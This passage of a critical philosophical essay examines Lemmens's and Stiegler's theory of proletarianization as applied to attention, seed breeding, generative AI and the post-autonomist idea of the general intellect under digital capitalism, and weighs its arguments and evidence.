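Stiegler doesn't think capturing attention is bad in itself, because every culture does it. A teacher who reads a difficult book with a class captures the pupils' attention and helps to form it. He therefore criticizes Foucault's account of schools in *Discipline and Punish*, which has them producing docile bodies much as barracks do. Schools also teach a discipline of knowledge, through which pupils learn to follow an argument and find fault with it, and Stiegler notes that Foucault owed his own career to them. Because Foucault overlooked this discipline, he also missed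 the growing conflict between schools and the media industries over the attention of the young. Lemmens wants schools to be the main place where people learn to use digital media critically.

In the same article, Lemmens suggested that the internet could help people resist psychopower because its users can send as well as receive, unlike television viewers. His examples included YouTube, Facebook and MySpace. He warned that the internet could serve control as well as emancipation, but his examples have aged badly, because advertising-funded platforms sell their users' attention even though those users can all speak.

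### Desire, drives and addiction

Stiegler draws on his theory of the libidinal economy, the way a society forms and uses the energy of desire, to explain why a battle over attention makes people lose knowledge. He starts from Freud's account of the drives, which press for satisfaction and subside once they are satisfied. People can also bind their drives to something they will never use up, such as a craft, another person or an idea of justice, and Stiegler reserves the word "desire" for these attachments. A soft drink quenches a thirst in a minute, whereas a pianist finds more to learn the better they play and may stay attached to music for a lifetime. Stiegler calls the pianist's path a long circuit because it runs through years of practice, the help of teachers and the work of earlier musicians. A short circuit bypasses all of these and goes straight to satisfaction.

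Learning a demanding skill requires wanting something for a long time, so people whose desires shrink back into drives will also learn less. Losing knowledge also weakens desire, since someone who knows nothing about music has little reason to want to play it well. Media can support either desire or drives. A serialized novel makes its readers wait and remember, while a feed can offer something new every few seconds. According to Lemmens, Stiegler thought that capital's exploitation of these media was destroying libidinal energy itself, and with it people's critical attention to themselves and others.

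The interview's title comes from Stiegler's description of the result. An honest personnel manager, he said, would admit that workers no longer want to work and consumers no longer want to consume, because the system gives them no pleasure. In a survey he attributed to Juliet Schor, 81 percent of Americans called consumption bad for themselves and for the country. When Lemmens remarked that they went on consuming, Stiegler compared them to heroin addicts, who also condemn the drug they take, as William Burroughs did in *Naked Lunch*. Marketing began as a means of control, he argued, but no one can govern addicts, and he expected whole populations to become uncontrollable within five or ten years.

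The survey does not show addiction, because people may disapprove of consumption and still buy a car because there is no bus, or new clothes because their colleagues would notice the old ones. Stiegler would need evidence of craving or withdrawal among ordinary consumers, not only compulsive shoppers, to show that the comparison with heroin is more than a figure of speech.

Lemmens has since used the theory to explain a failure of environmental policy. *Ecomodernism and the Libidinal Economy* (2023), which he co-wrote, examines why plans for a bio-based economy, in which biological resources replace fossil ones, rely so heavily on technological innovation. According to its abstract on PhilPeople, consumer capitalism has tied people's desires to quick satisfactions, so a biorefinery, which makes fuel and materials from plants, ends up feeding the same habits as an oil refinery. That may be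 true of consumers, but a biorefinery also has to repay its lenders and compete with oil, and these pressures would make its managers think short-term whatever anyone desired.

### The case of seed

Lemmens worked out the concept of proletarianization in most detail for plant breeding. Around 2009 he was studying open-source methods in genomics at Wageningen University. Stiegler had already written about farming as a system of care, and Lemmens applied this idea to genetic engineering in his 2014 article on agriculture.

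Farmers who save their own seed choose the plants that did best, perhaps in a dry year, and sow seed from them the next season. Over generations, this produces varieties suited to local conditions. These farmers create new forms of life as well as reproducing old ones. Lemmens holds that this know-how and the responsibility it brings make someone a farmer.

Genetic engineering moves much of the work of crop breeding to laboratories. Lemmens objects to large companies making the techniques and the seed their private property, not to the move itself. He says farmers and biotechnologists could in principle share the responsibility, but a farmer who buys patented seed may have no right to save it or breed from it. Without practice, the farmer's skill fades, and the farmer no longer has any part in deciding what future crops will be like. Lemmens adds that the scientists who take over are in a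 similar position, since more and more of them work for the same corporations.

The argument differs from the usual economic criticism. Kloppenburg (2010), in *Impeding Dispossession, Enabling Repossession*, describes the corporate appropriation of genetic resources as accumulation by dispossession, in which companies grow by taking what others had held. Some opponents have called for companies to pay the communities whose seed they collect, a demand Kloppenburg considers too accommodating. Lemmens has a further reason to reject it, since farmers who received a fair price would still lose their know-how.

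Other opponents reject genetic engineering altogether. *Deproletarianizing Agriculture* calls this a grave error. Its abstract largely matches that of Lemmens's 2014 article on open-source biotechnology. Lemmens expects the cure to come from genetic engineering itself, through open-source breeding. Open-source licences guarantee everyone the freedom to breed from the seed but do not forbid selling it (Kloppenburg 2013). In the United States, breeders, farmers and campaigners formed an Open Source Seed Initiative, which also aims to combine farmers' skills with those of plant scientists.

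Lemmens regards this as deproletarianization, the recovery of lost knowledge and skill, because farmers would again help develop the technology they depend on. Cheaper seed alone would not be enough. He says only that open source may be a first step, and he allows that farmers who regained control might choose less biotechnology.

The case illustrates the concept well but leaves a lot unproved. American farmers began buying hybrid maize in the 1930s, and they had to buy new seed every year because the offspring of hybrids yield less. Many had therefore stopped selecting their own maize about half a century before genetic engineering, and without gene patents. Lemmens does not compare what farmers knew before and after the new technologies arrived, so the article cannot show how much of the loss those technologies caused.

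The remedy is also uncertain. *Recovering res communis from res propia* (Ajates, Bocci and colleagues, 2025), which Kloppenburg co-authored, describes "seed enclosures" that keep farmers and many breeders from freely using, sharing and improving seed. This supports Lemmens on access. But a licence permits farmers to breed seed without giving them the ability or a laboratory to do it. If only professional breeders used open-source seed, it would weaken the companies' control but leave most farmers as proletarianized as before.

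### Loss and ordinary delegation

People are often glad to hand over skills, and few who own a washing machine want to go back to the washboard. When Lemmens asked how exteriorization and proletarianization are related, Stiegler answered that a technique strengthens people's individuation if it frees time for them to develop other abilities, but weakens them if it only makes them dependent. Individuation is Simondon's term for the continuing process by which a person or a group becomes something distinct. The Sophists used writing to make the young men of Athens dependent, while Plato's Academy used it to train thought. Stiegler takes Kant to mean something similar about his own books, which a reader may use to think or to avoid thinking.

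Stiegler uses the word "proletarianization" in two ways. He applies it to every transfer of knowledge to technics, which would include the first flint knife, and he also uses it as an accusation. The accusation is justified only when nothing makes up for the lost knowledge.

The seed case also suggests that free time is the wrong test, or at least not the only one. A farmer who buys patented seed might spend the hours saved learning the violin. By Stiegler's test the farmer has gained, but Lemmens would still see a loss, because the farmer no longer helps develop the system the farm depends on. Lemmens's criterion explains why ordinary division of labour is harmless. When one villager breeds the seed and another mends the tractors, each can question the other, learn the other's craft and take it over if necessary.

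Participation is a better test than free time because it applies to groups and to the terms on which people depend on a system, but it is very demanding. Hardly anyone takes part in developing antibiotics, and patients do not seem worse off for it. Lemmens could limit the test to knowledge that is central to a way of life, as he thinks breeding is to farming, but many people who buy all their seed consider themselves farmers.

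Stiegler and Lemmens rely mainly on historical interpretation and examples for evidence. Stiegler spoke of a global attention deficit disorder, and in the interview he said that 15 percent of young Americans were taking drugs such as Ritalin and Prozac. That figure depends on how readily doctors prescribe as well as on how well young people concentrate, and it includes Prozac, which is an antidepressant. A test of the claim that whole populations are losing knowledge would also have to count the new skills people acquire, since someone who forgets how to read a map may learn to edit film. Without such a test, the claim is plausible but unproven.

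### Generative AI

Other readers of Stiegler have applied proletarianization to generative AI, programs that produce text, images and other material on request. In *Proletarianization of the Mind*, Nony (2024) argues that networked systems collect data about people before those people are aware of it, pass the data to other machines and use the results to steer behaviour. She considers this a greater danger than the programs' imitation of creative work.

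Anne Alombert, a philosopher at Université Paris 8, puts more weight on the imitation. Her university page lists a 2024 article on "noetic proletarianization", the proletarianization of the mind. According to Citéphilo's announcement of her November 2025 talk, *La bêtise artificielle* (artificial stupidity), simulating people's capacities to write, speak and create leads to their proletarianization. In *L’intelligence artificielle peut-elle être collective ?*, Alombert (2025) asks whether people could escape the hold of private companies by producing AI collectively. She does not conclude that they should give the technology up.

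Alombert's claim is easier to check. If she is right, people who let a program write for them should become worse at writing without it, and researchers could test whether they do.

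## The general intellect under digital capitalism: its loss of power and possible recovery

When many people lose knowledge to the same technical systems, they may also become less able to act together. Lemmens considers this possibility in his essay on the digital pharmakon (online 2015, print 2017), where he asks whether digital networks strengthen or weaken social autonomy, people's ability to decide collectively how they live and work. He turns first to the post-autonomists, a Marxist current with Italian roots that includes Antonio Negri, Paolo Virno, Maurizio Lazzarato, Franco Berardi and Negri's American co-author Michael Hardt. They have written much about technology and class struggle, but Lemmens finds no explicit philosophy of technology in their work and wants to supply one from Stiegler.

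### From machines to brains

The post-autonomists take their central concept, the general intellect, from the "Fragment on Machines", a short part of the *Grundrisse*, Marx's notebooks of 1857 and 1858. Marx describes a factory whose machines embody so much science that the workers merely attend to them. He foresaw a stage when "general social knowledge", which he called the general intellect, would become "a direct force of production". *Appropriation of Digital Machines and Appropriation* identifies this stage with an information economy. Marx located the general intellect in the machinery, and because the employer owns the machinery, workers face their own society's knowledge as a power over them.

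Italian Marxists had practical reasons for reading the Fragment. As Solange Manche recounts in *The problem is proletarianisation, not capitalism*, people from the agricultural South moved to the industrial North after the Second World War, and unskilled assembly-line workers replaced skilled workers. The trade unions still relied on workers' skills as leverage in bargaining, though fewer workers had them. The workerists, from whom the post-autonomists descend, noticed that even a small strike could now stop a whole line. Renato Solmi published a translation of the Fragment in the journal *Quaderni Rossi* in 1964. In the 1970s, Negri and others turned to a new class of intellectual and technical workers, and in 1996 Lazzarato coined the term "immaterial labour" for work that draws on people's communication and initiative.

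The French economist Yann Moulier-Boutang used the term "cognitive capitalism" for an economy that depends on such work. He compared the people in it to bees, whose honey is worth less than the pollination they do while gathering nectar. Companies similarly profit from ideas, conversations and habits of cooperation that people develop outside working hours.

With this economy in mind, the post-autonomists reversed Marx's concept, arguing that the general intellect consists of the languages, skills and knowledge of living workers. Unlike a factory worker, who needed the owner's machine, a translator carries the main means of production in their head. Negri calls this fixed capital inside the brain, using the economists' term for plant and equipment. He concludes that workers have taken back part of the means of production and depend less and less on capital, and that proletarianization is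 therefore ending.

Workers can have the knowledge their work requires without controlling the means of production. A translator may know two languages perfectly and still get all their work through a platform that sets the price and can close their account. The platform's servers and software are also means of production, and few translators own them. According to Manche, Stiegler similarly criticised talk of "immaterial" labour for overlooking the devices that such labour depends on.

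### Hardt and Negri against Berardi

Hardt and Negri, in the trilogy that began with *Empire* (2000), expect digital networks to favour workers on balance. They call the exploited class the multitude, and include in it office workers, peasants, houseworkers and hackers, who can act together without becoming alike. The multitude mainly produces cooperation and communication, which it also needs for further production, so in principle it can do without employers. Hardt and Negri recognise that networks help employers watch people, but they see networked cooperation as a model for a worldwide democracy in which the multitude governs itself.

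Berardi describes the same workers, whom he calls the cognitariat, as exhausted. In his e-flux essay *Cognitarian Subjectivation*, he contrasts cyberspace, which can expand and accelerate without limit, with cybertime, the time people have for attention, memory and imagination. According to Lemmens, Berardi argues that the growing gap between them leads to panic, depression and attention disorders. The network also cuts working time into fragments, so people don't form the ties that solidarity requires. Berardi thinks the general intellect has almost boundless abilities but no consciousness of itself. He wants politics to become a kind of therapy that redirects desire from competition to friendship and community, and at one point he recommends "radical passivity".

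Berardi attributes the exhaustion both to limited attention and to people's need to stay connected and keep up with the network to earn a living. Limited attention can't explain it alone, since large libraries have for centuries held more than anyone could read without driving their readers to despair, but those readers were under no pressure to respond quickly. The harm then comes from the terms on which people work as much as from the quantity of information.

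### Lemmens's verdict

Lemmens sides with Berardi's diagnosis and supports it with Stiegler's ideas. Networks take over mental functions that workers used to perform. Since the general intellect consists of such abilities, it is undergoing proletarianization. Lemmens grants Lazzarato's point that networks let brains cooperate, but holds that capital has so far mostly controlled this cooperation and taken what it produces. Stiegler calls the result "systemic stupidity", and Lemmens summarizes it as cognitive capitalism destroying cognition.

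For Marx, a proletarian is someone who lacks means of production, while for Stiegler it is someone who lacks knowledge. If knowledge has become the chief means of production, as Negri says, a worker who loses it is a proletarian in both senses. Lemmens can therefore accept Negri's account of the economy and still reject his conclusion.

Lemmens does less to show that the loss is taking place. *Measure or Misery* (Jager and Overwijk, 2021) criticizes Hardt and Negri on other grounds, for neglecting people's dependence on the market, cuts to social rights and labour's declining bargaining power. These could weaken workers even if they kept their knowledge. A skilled designer may accept bad terms because the rent is due and someone else would take the job. To rule out this simpler explanation, Lemmens would have to show that designers have become less capable as well as less powerful.

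Hardt and Negri have since moved closer to Lemmens's position. Lemmens points out that in *Declaration* (2012) they called social media useful but no replacement for people being physically together. According to Generation Online's *Tous ensemble*, a review of their later book *Assembly*, they accept that the general intellect, as fixed capital, can serve as a weapon "anti-socially", and much of what they once called immaterial labour now appears as "digital Taylorism", routine work at a screen. In *The Appropriation of Fixed Capital*, based on a May 2017 talk, Negri concludes that people can establish autonomous digital spheres through social struggles. Lemmens's view is similar, since he mainly objects to the idea that networked work produces autonomy by itself.

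### The same networks as a remedy

Lemmens faults Berardi for offering no way to change the networks from within, and attributes this to Berardi's lack of a theory of how people and technologies shape each other. If every technology is a pharmakon, the networks that weaken the general intellect can also restore it. Lemmens goes further and says they can do this like no other technology.

What he hopes for is an associated milieu, a technical environment whose users help to shape it. A conversation has this character, because anyone who can follow it can also join in. Broadcast television does not, because viewers receive what others have made. Lemmens takes from Stiegler four features that suit digital networks to the purpose better than radio or television:

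- Multilinearity means that people can follow different paths at different times, as they do with podcasts, instead of all watching the same programme at eight o'clock.
- Annotability lets users tag and comment on material, and so build up descriptions of it from below.
- Hypermediality is the capacity to handle everything that grammatization has broken into units, from texts to genomic sequences.
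- Bidirectionality, which Lemmens considers the most important, allows receivers to be senders.

All four features are real, but companies can use each of them. Personalized feeds depend on everyone following a different path, which may leave no common experience to discuss. Advertisers learn what people like from their tags and comments. A system that handles every kind of record lets one company combine a person's messages, purchases and medical data. People who send as well as receive also leave more data. Lemmens does not claim that the features are enough, and he says that networks left to the market will only increase heteronomy. But calling them "ideally suited" to autonomy is too strong, because they suit surveillance equally well.

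He sees the beginnings of a countermovement in free software, peer-to-peer projects, Wikipedia, WikiLeaks and the loose hacker collective Anonymous. Its models are hackers in the older sense, programmers who share their work and care about doing it well. Stiegler calls such projects deproletarianization, but the term fits some better than others. Someone who edits Wikipedia learns to find sources and defend changes when strangers object, while someone who reads leaked cables on WikiLeaks gains information without necessarily learning a skill. Most people who use Wikipedia never edit it, so they don't get an editor's practice in these skills.

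### The break with Stiegler

After mostly using Stiegler to correct the post-autonomists, Lemmens uses them to correct Stiegler, who in his view has no analysis of class. He means an account of what they call recomposition, in which scattered workers become a self-conscious political force. Stiegler looked to governments and public institutions to support alternatives to consumerism. Lemmens calls this "more than a bit naive", because he believes that capital and the state are jointly waging a class war against working people. He argues that the therapy has to come from below and aim at a new organization of society. In his reply to his commentators, he says that Stiegler fights capitalism's proletarianizing tendencies, while he himself wants to fight capitalism as such.

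Stiegler's later economic proposals give Lemmens's suspicion some support. As Manche describes it, Stiegler's "contributive income" would pay people for acquiring and passing on knowledge, on the model of the French support scheme for workers in the performing arts. It would supplement wages from temporary jobs. Researchers and officials tried out his ideas in Plaine Commune, an area of Greater Paris with nearly half a million inhabitants and a lot of insecure work. The companies Orange and Dassault Systèmes helped fund the research, and the first steps included training residents in digital skills that employers wanted. Manche finds this closer to neoliberalism than to Marx. Stiegler did say in one of his last interviews that he wanted to end capitalism, "or to do something else in the meanwhile", but she concludes that his work is about what to do in the meanwhile.

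Lemmens exaggerates when he calls the brutality of the present class war unprecedented. Nineteenth-century governments sent troops against strikers. His objection to public institutions also conflicts with his earlier hopes for schools, since most schools are public and someone in government has to decide what they teach.

Together with three colleagues, Lemmens developed the alternative in a 2015 article on technological mediation and power. They follow the post-autonomist view that capital needs labour but labour could in principle do without capital, so resistance comes first and capital reacts to it. They place this resistance in production rather than in parliaments or public consultations. Technology conditions the struggle much as weaponry conditions a war, since trenches and nuclear missiles lead to quite different conflicts. Their main example is free software, a movement Richard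 Stallman started in the 1980s. He and others wrote programs that users could study and change; he did not petition companies to treat users better.

### Milberry's and Verbeek's objections

Milberry sympathized with the essay but, by Lemmens's account, thought the general intellect explains more than he allowed. He takes her to mean that immaterial labour makes workers more autonomous more or less automatically, which may be a stronger claim than she intended. He answers that networks currently proletarianize people far more than they empower them, and he cites what he calls a vast body of empirically based literature. Most of the works he lists are critical essays and books for general readers, such as Nicholas Carr's *The Shallows* and Eli Pariser's *The Filter Bubble*. They give reasons to worry about distraction and corporate control, but they don't measure what workers collectively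 know. Lemmens concedes that Berardi's picture is fairly reductionist, though he thinks it captures the dominant trends.

Milberry also called for democratic control of technology, in line with her teacher Feenberg. Lemmens considers this pointless under capitalism because, as his co-written article argues, industry has no reason to share decisions about design unless the market rewards it or public authorities force it to. But public enforcement is a large exception. The article recounts Feenberg's example of pavements, which designers built without regard for disabled people until disability rights laws made access a public matter. This change happened under capitalism, and wheelchair users gained a good deal from it.

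Verbeek (2015) gave a more hostile response in *The Struggle for Technology*. He objects that Lemmens studies no actual technologies and applies Marxist and psychoanalytic ideas that are older than the devices in question. He adds that it is not always clear whether Lemmens is speaking for himself or for the authors he cites. Lemmens admits that the essay contains no close analyses but answers that he did describe the general characteristics of networks. He also thinks it unrealistic to study devices apart from the economy that produces them, as postphenomenologists usually do. That is a fair complaint about postphenomenology, but it doesn't supply the missing analyses. Lemmens wants to change the algorithms that serve capital, which requires finding out which algorithms they are and how they work.

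Verbeek also argues that networks open political spaces as well as closing them, and mentions the "Facebook revolutions" in Iran, Egypt and Tunisia. He gives little evidence for this. He offers no study of these events, warns against overrating social media's part in them, and mistakenly places Cairo's Tahrir Square in Turkey. Lemmens replies that he too believes networks can create new forms of political agency, but he doubts that they did so in 2011. He cites the political theorist Jodi Dean, who took part in Occupy and attributed its success to people gathering outdoors.

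Finally, Verbeek suspects that Lemmens's call to use technologies as weapons sets human beings against technology again. This misreads the essay, since Lemmens wants to fight capitalism with its own technologies, not to fight the technologies themselves. But a weapon is an odd image for him to choose, because it suggests a person who exists before picking it up, and Lemmens holds that technologies help to make the people who use them.

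### Who would carry out the recovery?

Lemmens ends the essay with ten questions instead of a programme, explaining that he has no space for the class analysis he considers necessary. He asks, among other things, how networks could slow life down, encourage solidarity and support deep attention. The first question is about what workers and citizens can do, but in most of the others he asks how the technologies can "be changed" or "be appropriated" without saying who would do it.

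The omission matters because, on his diagnosis, networks scatter people's attention and prevent solidarity, which leaves the people who need to take them over badly placed to do so. Lemmens answers briefly that the therapy will come from the multitude or, "more realistically", from its dissident and least proletarianized parts. This avoids a contradiction, because networks need not affect everyone equally. A programmer who understands the system may keep abilities that a call-centre worker reading from a script has lost.

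Yet the least proletarianized workers are often the best paid, and many of them own shares in the companies Lemmens wants them to oppose. He acknowledges that the hacker ethic is not necessarily anti-capitalist. Even if programmers did rebel, everyone else might have to adapt to what they built. To count as recovery in Lemmens's sense, the movement would have to teach as well as build, so it would still need schools or something like them.

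Lemmens's use of Dean also raises the possibility that some of the capacity for collective action may come from meetings, unions and neighbourhoods that depend much less on digital networks, if the protests of 2011 succeeded because people met in squares. Lemmens can answer that a movement which ignored the networks would leave them in the hands of companies. That is a good reason to fight over the networks, but it doesn't show that solidarity has to start there.

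### Commons and companies

Even successful projects may end up serving the firms they were supposed to replace. Lemmens and his co-authors noticed this in 2015, citing Android as an example of corporate open-source development and remarking on the irony of Facebook's chief executive calling himself a hacker. They took it as a sign that capital responds to labour's inventions by absorbing them. Moulier-Boutang's bee metaphor may help explain why this is so easy. If companies live on cooperation they don't pay for, volunteers who write excellent software may be giving them more of it.

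How a project is licensed and run makes some difference to how easily companies can absorb it. Stallman's GNU licence lets anyone use and change a program, provided that any version they distribute carries the same licence. This condition keeps the code free, but it depends on copyright law and the courts, so even this model of resistance from below needs the state. A company can also keep its changes to itself if it runs the modified program on its own servers and sells the service, because that does not count as distributing the program. Wikipedia has been harder to absorb because a non-profit foundation runs its servers and relies mainly on donations.

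Some writers in this tradition have lowered their expectations. The social philosopher André Gorz saw free-software activists as practising a kind of anarcho-communism that could spread within capitalism. Manche reports that McKenzie Wark, who published *A Hacker Manifesto* in 2004, later thought the hope of escaping commodification had perhaps been too romantic. In an interview with Open!, Negri describes the common, or what people produce and share together, as something others can annex and people must struggle to take back. Lemmens could accept all of this, because such capture is a reason to oppose capitalism as such. But it weakens his use of existing projects as signs that the turn has begun.

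Corporate involvement may weaken open-source projects more as examples of social autonomy than as examples of deproletarianization. A programmer whom Google pays to work on Android's open code may learn a great deal and pass it on to others, which would satisfy Stiegler's idea of deproletarianization. But the same programmer may have no say in what the system is for or what happens to its users' data. Social autonomy requires that say, and changing the owner would not guarantee it. Generation Online points to the history of cooperatives, where shared ownership has not been enough without cooperative decision-making.
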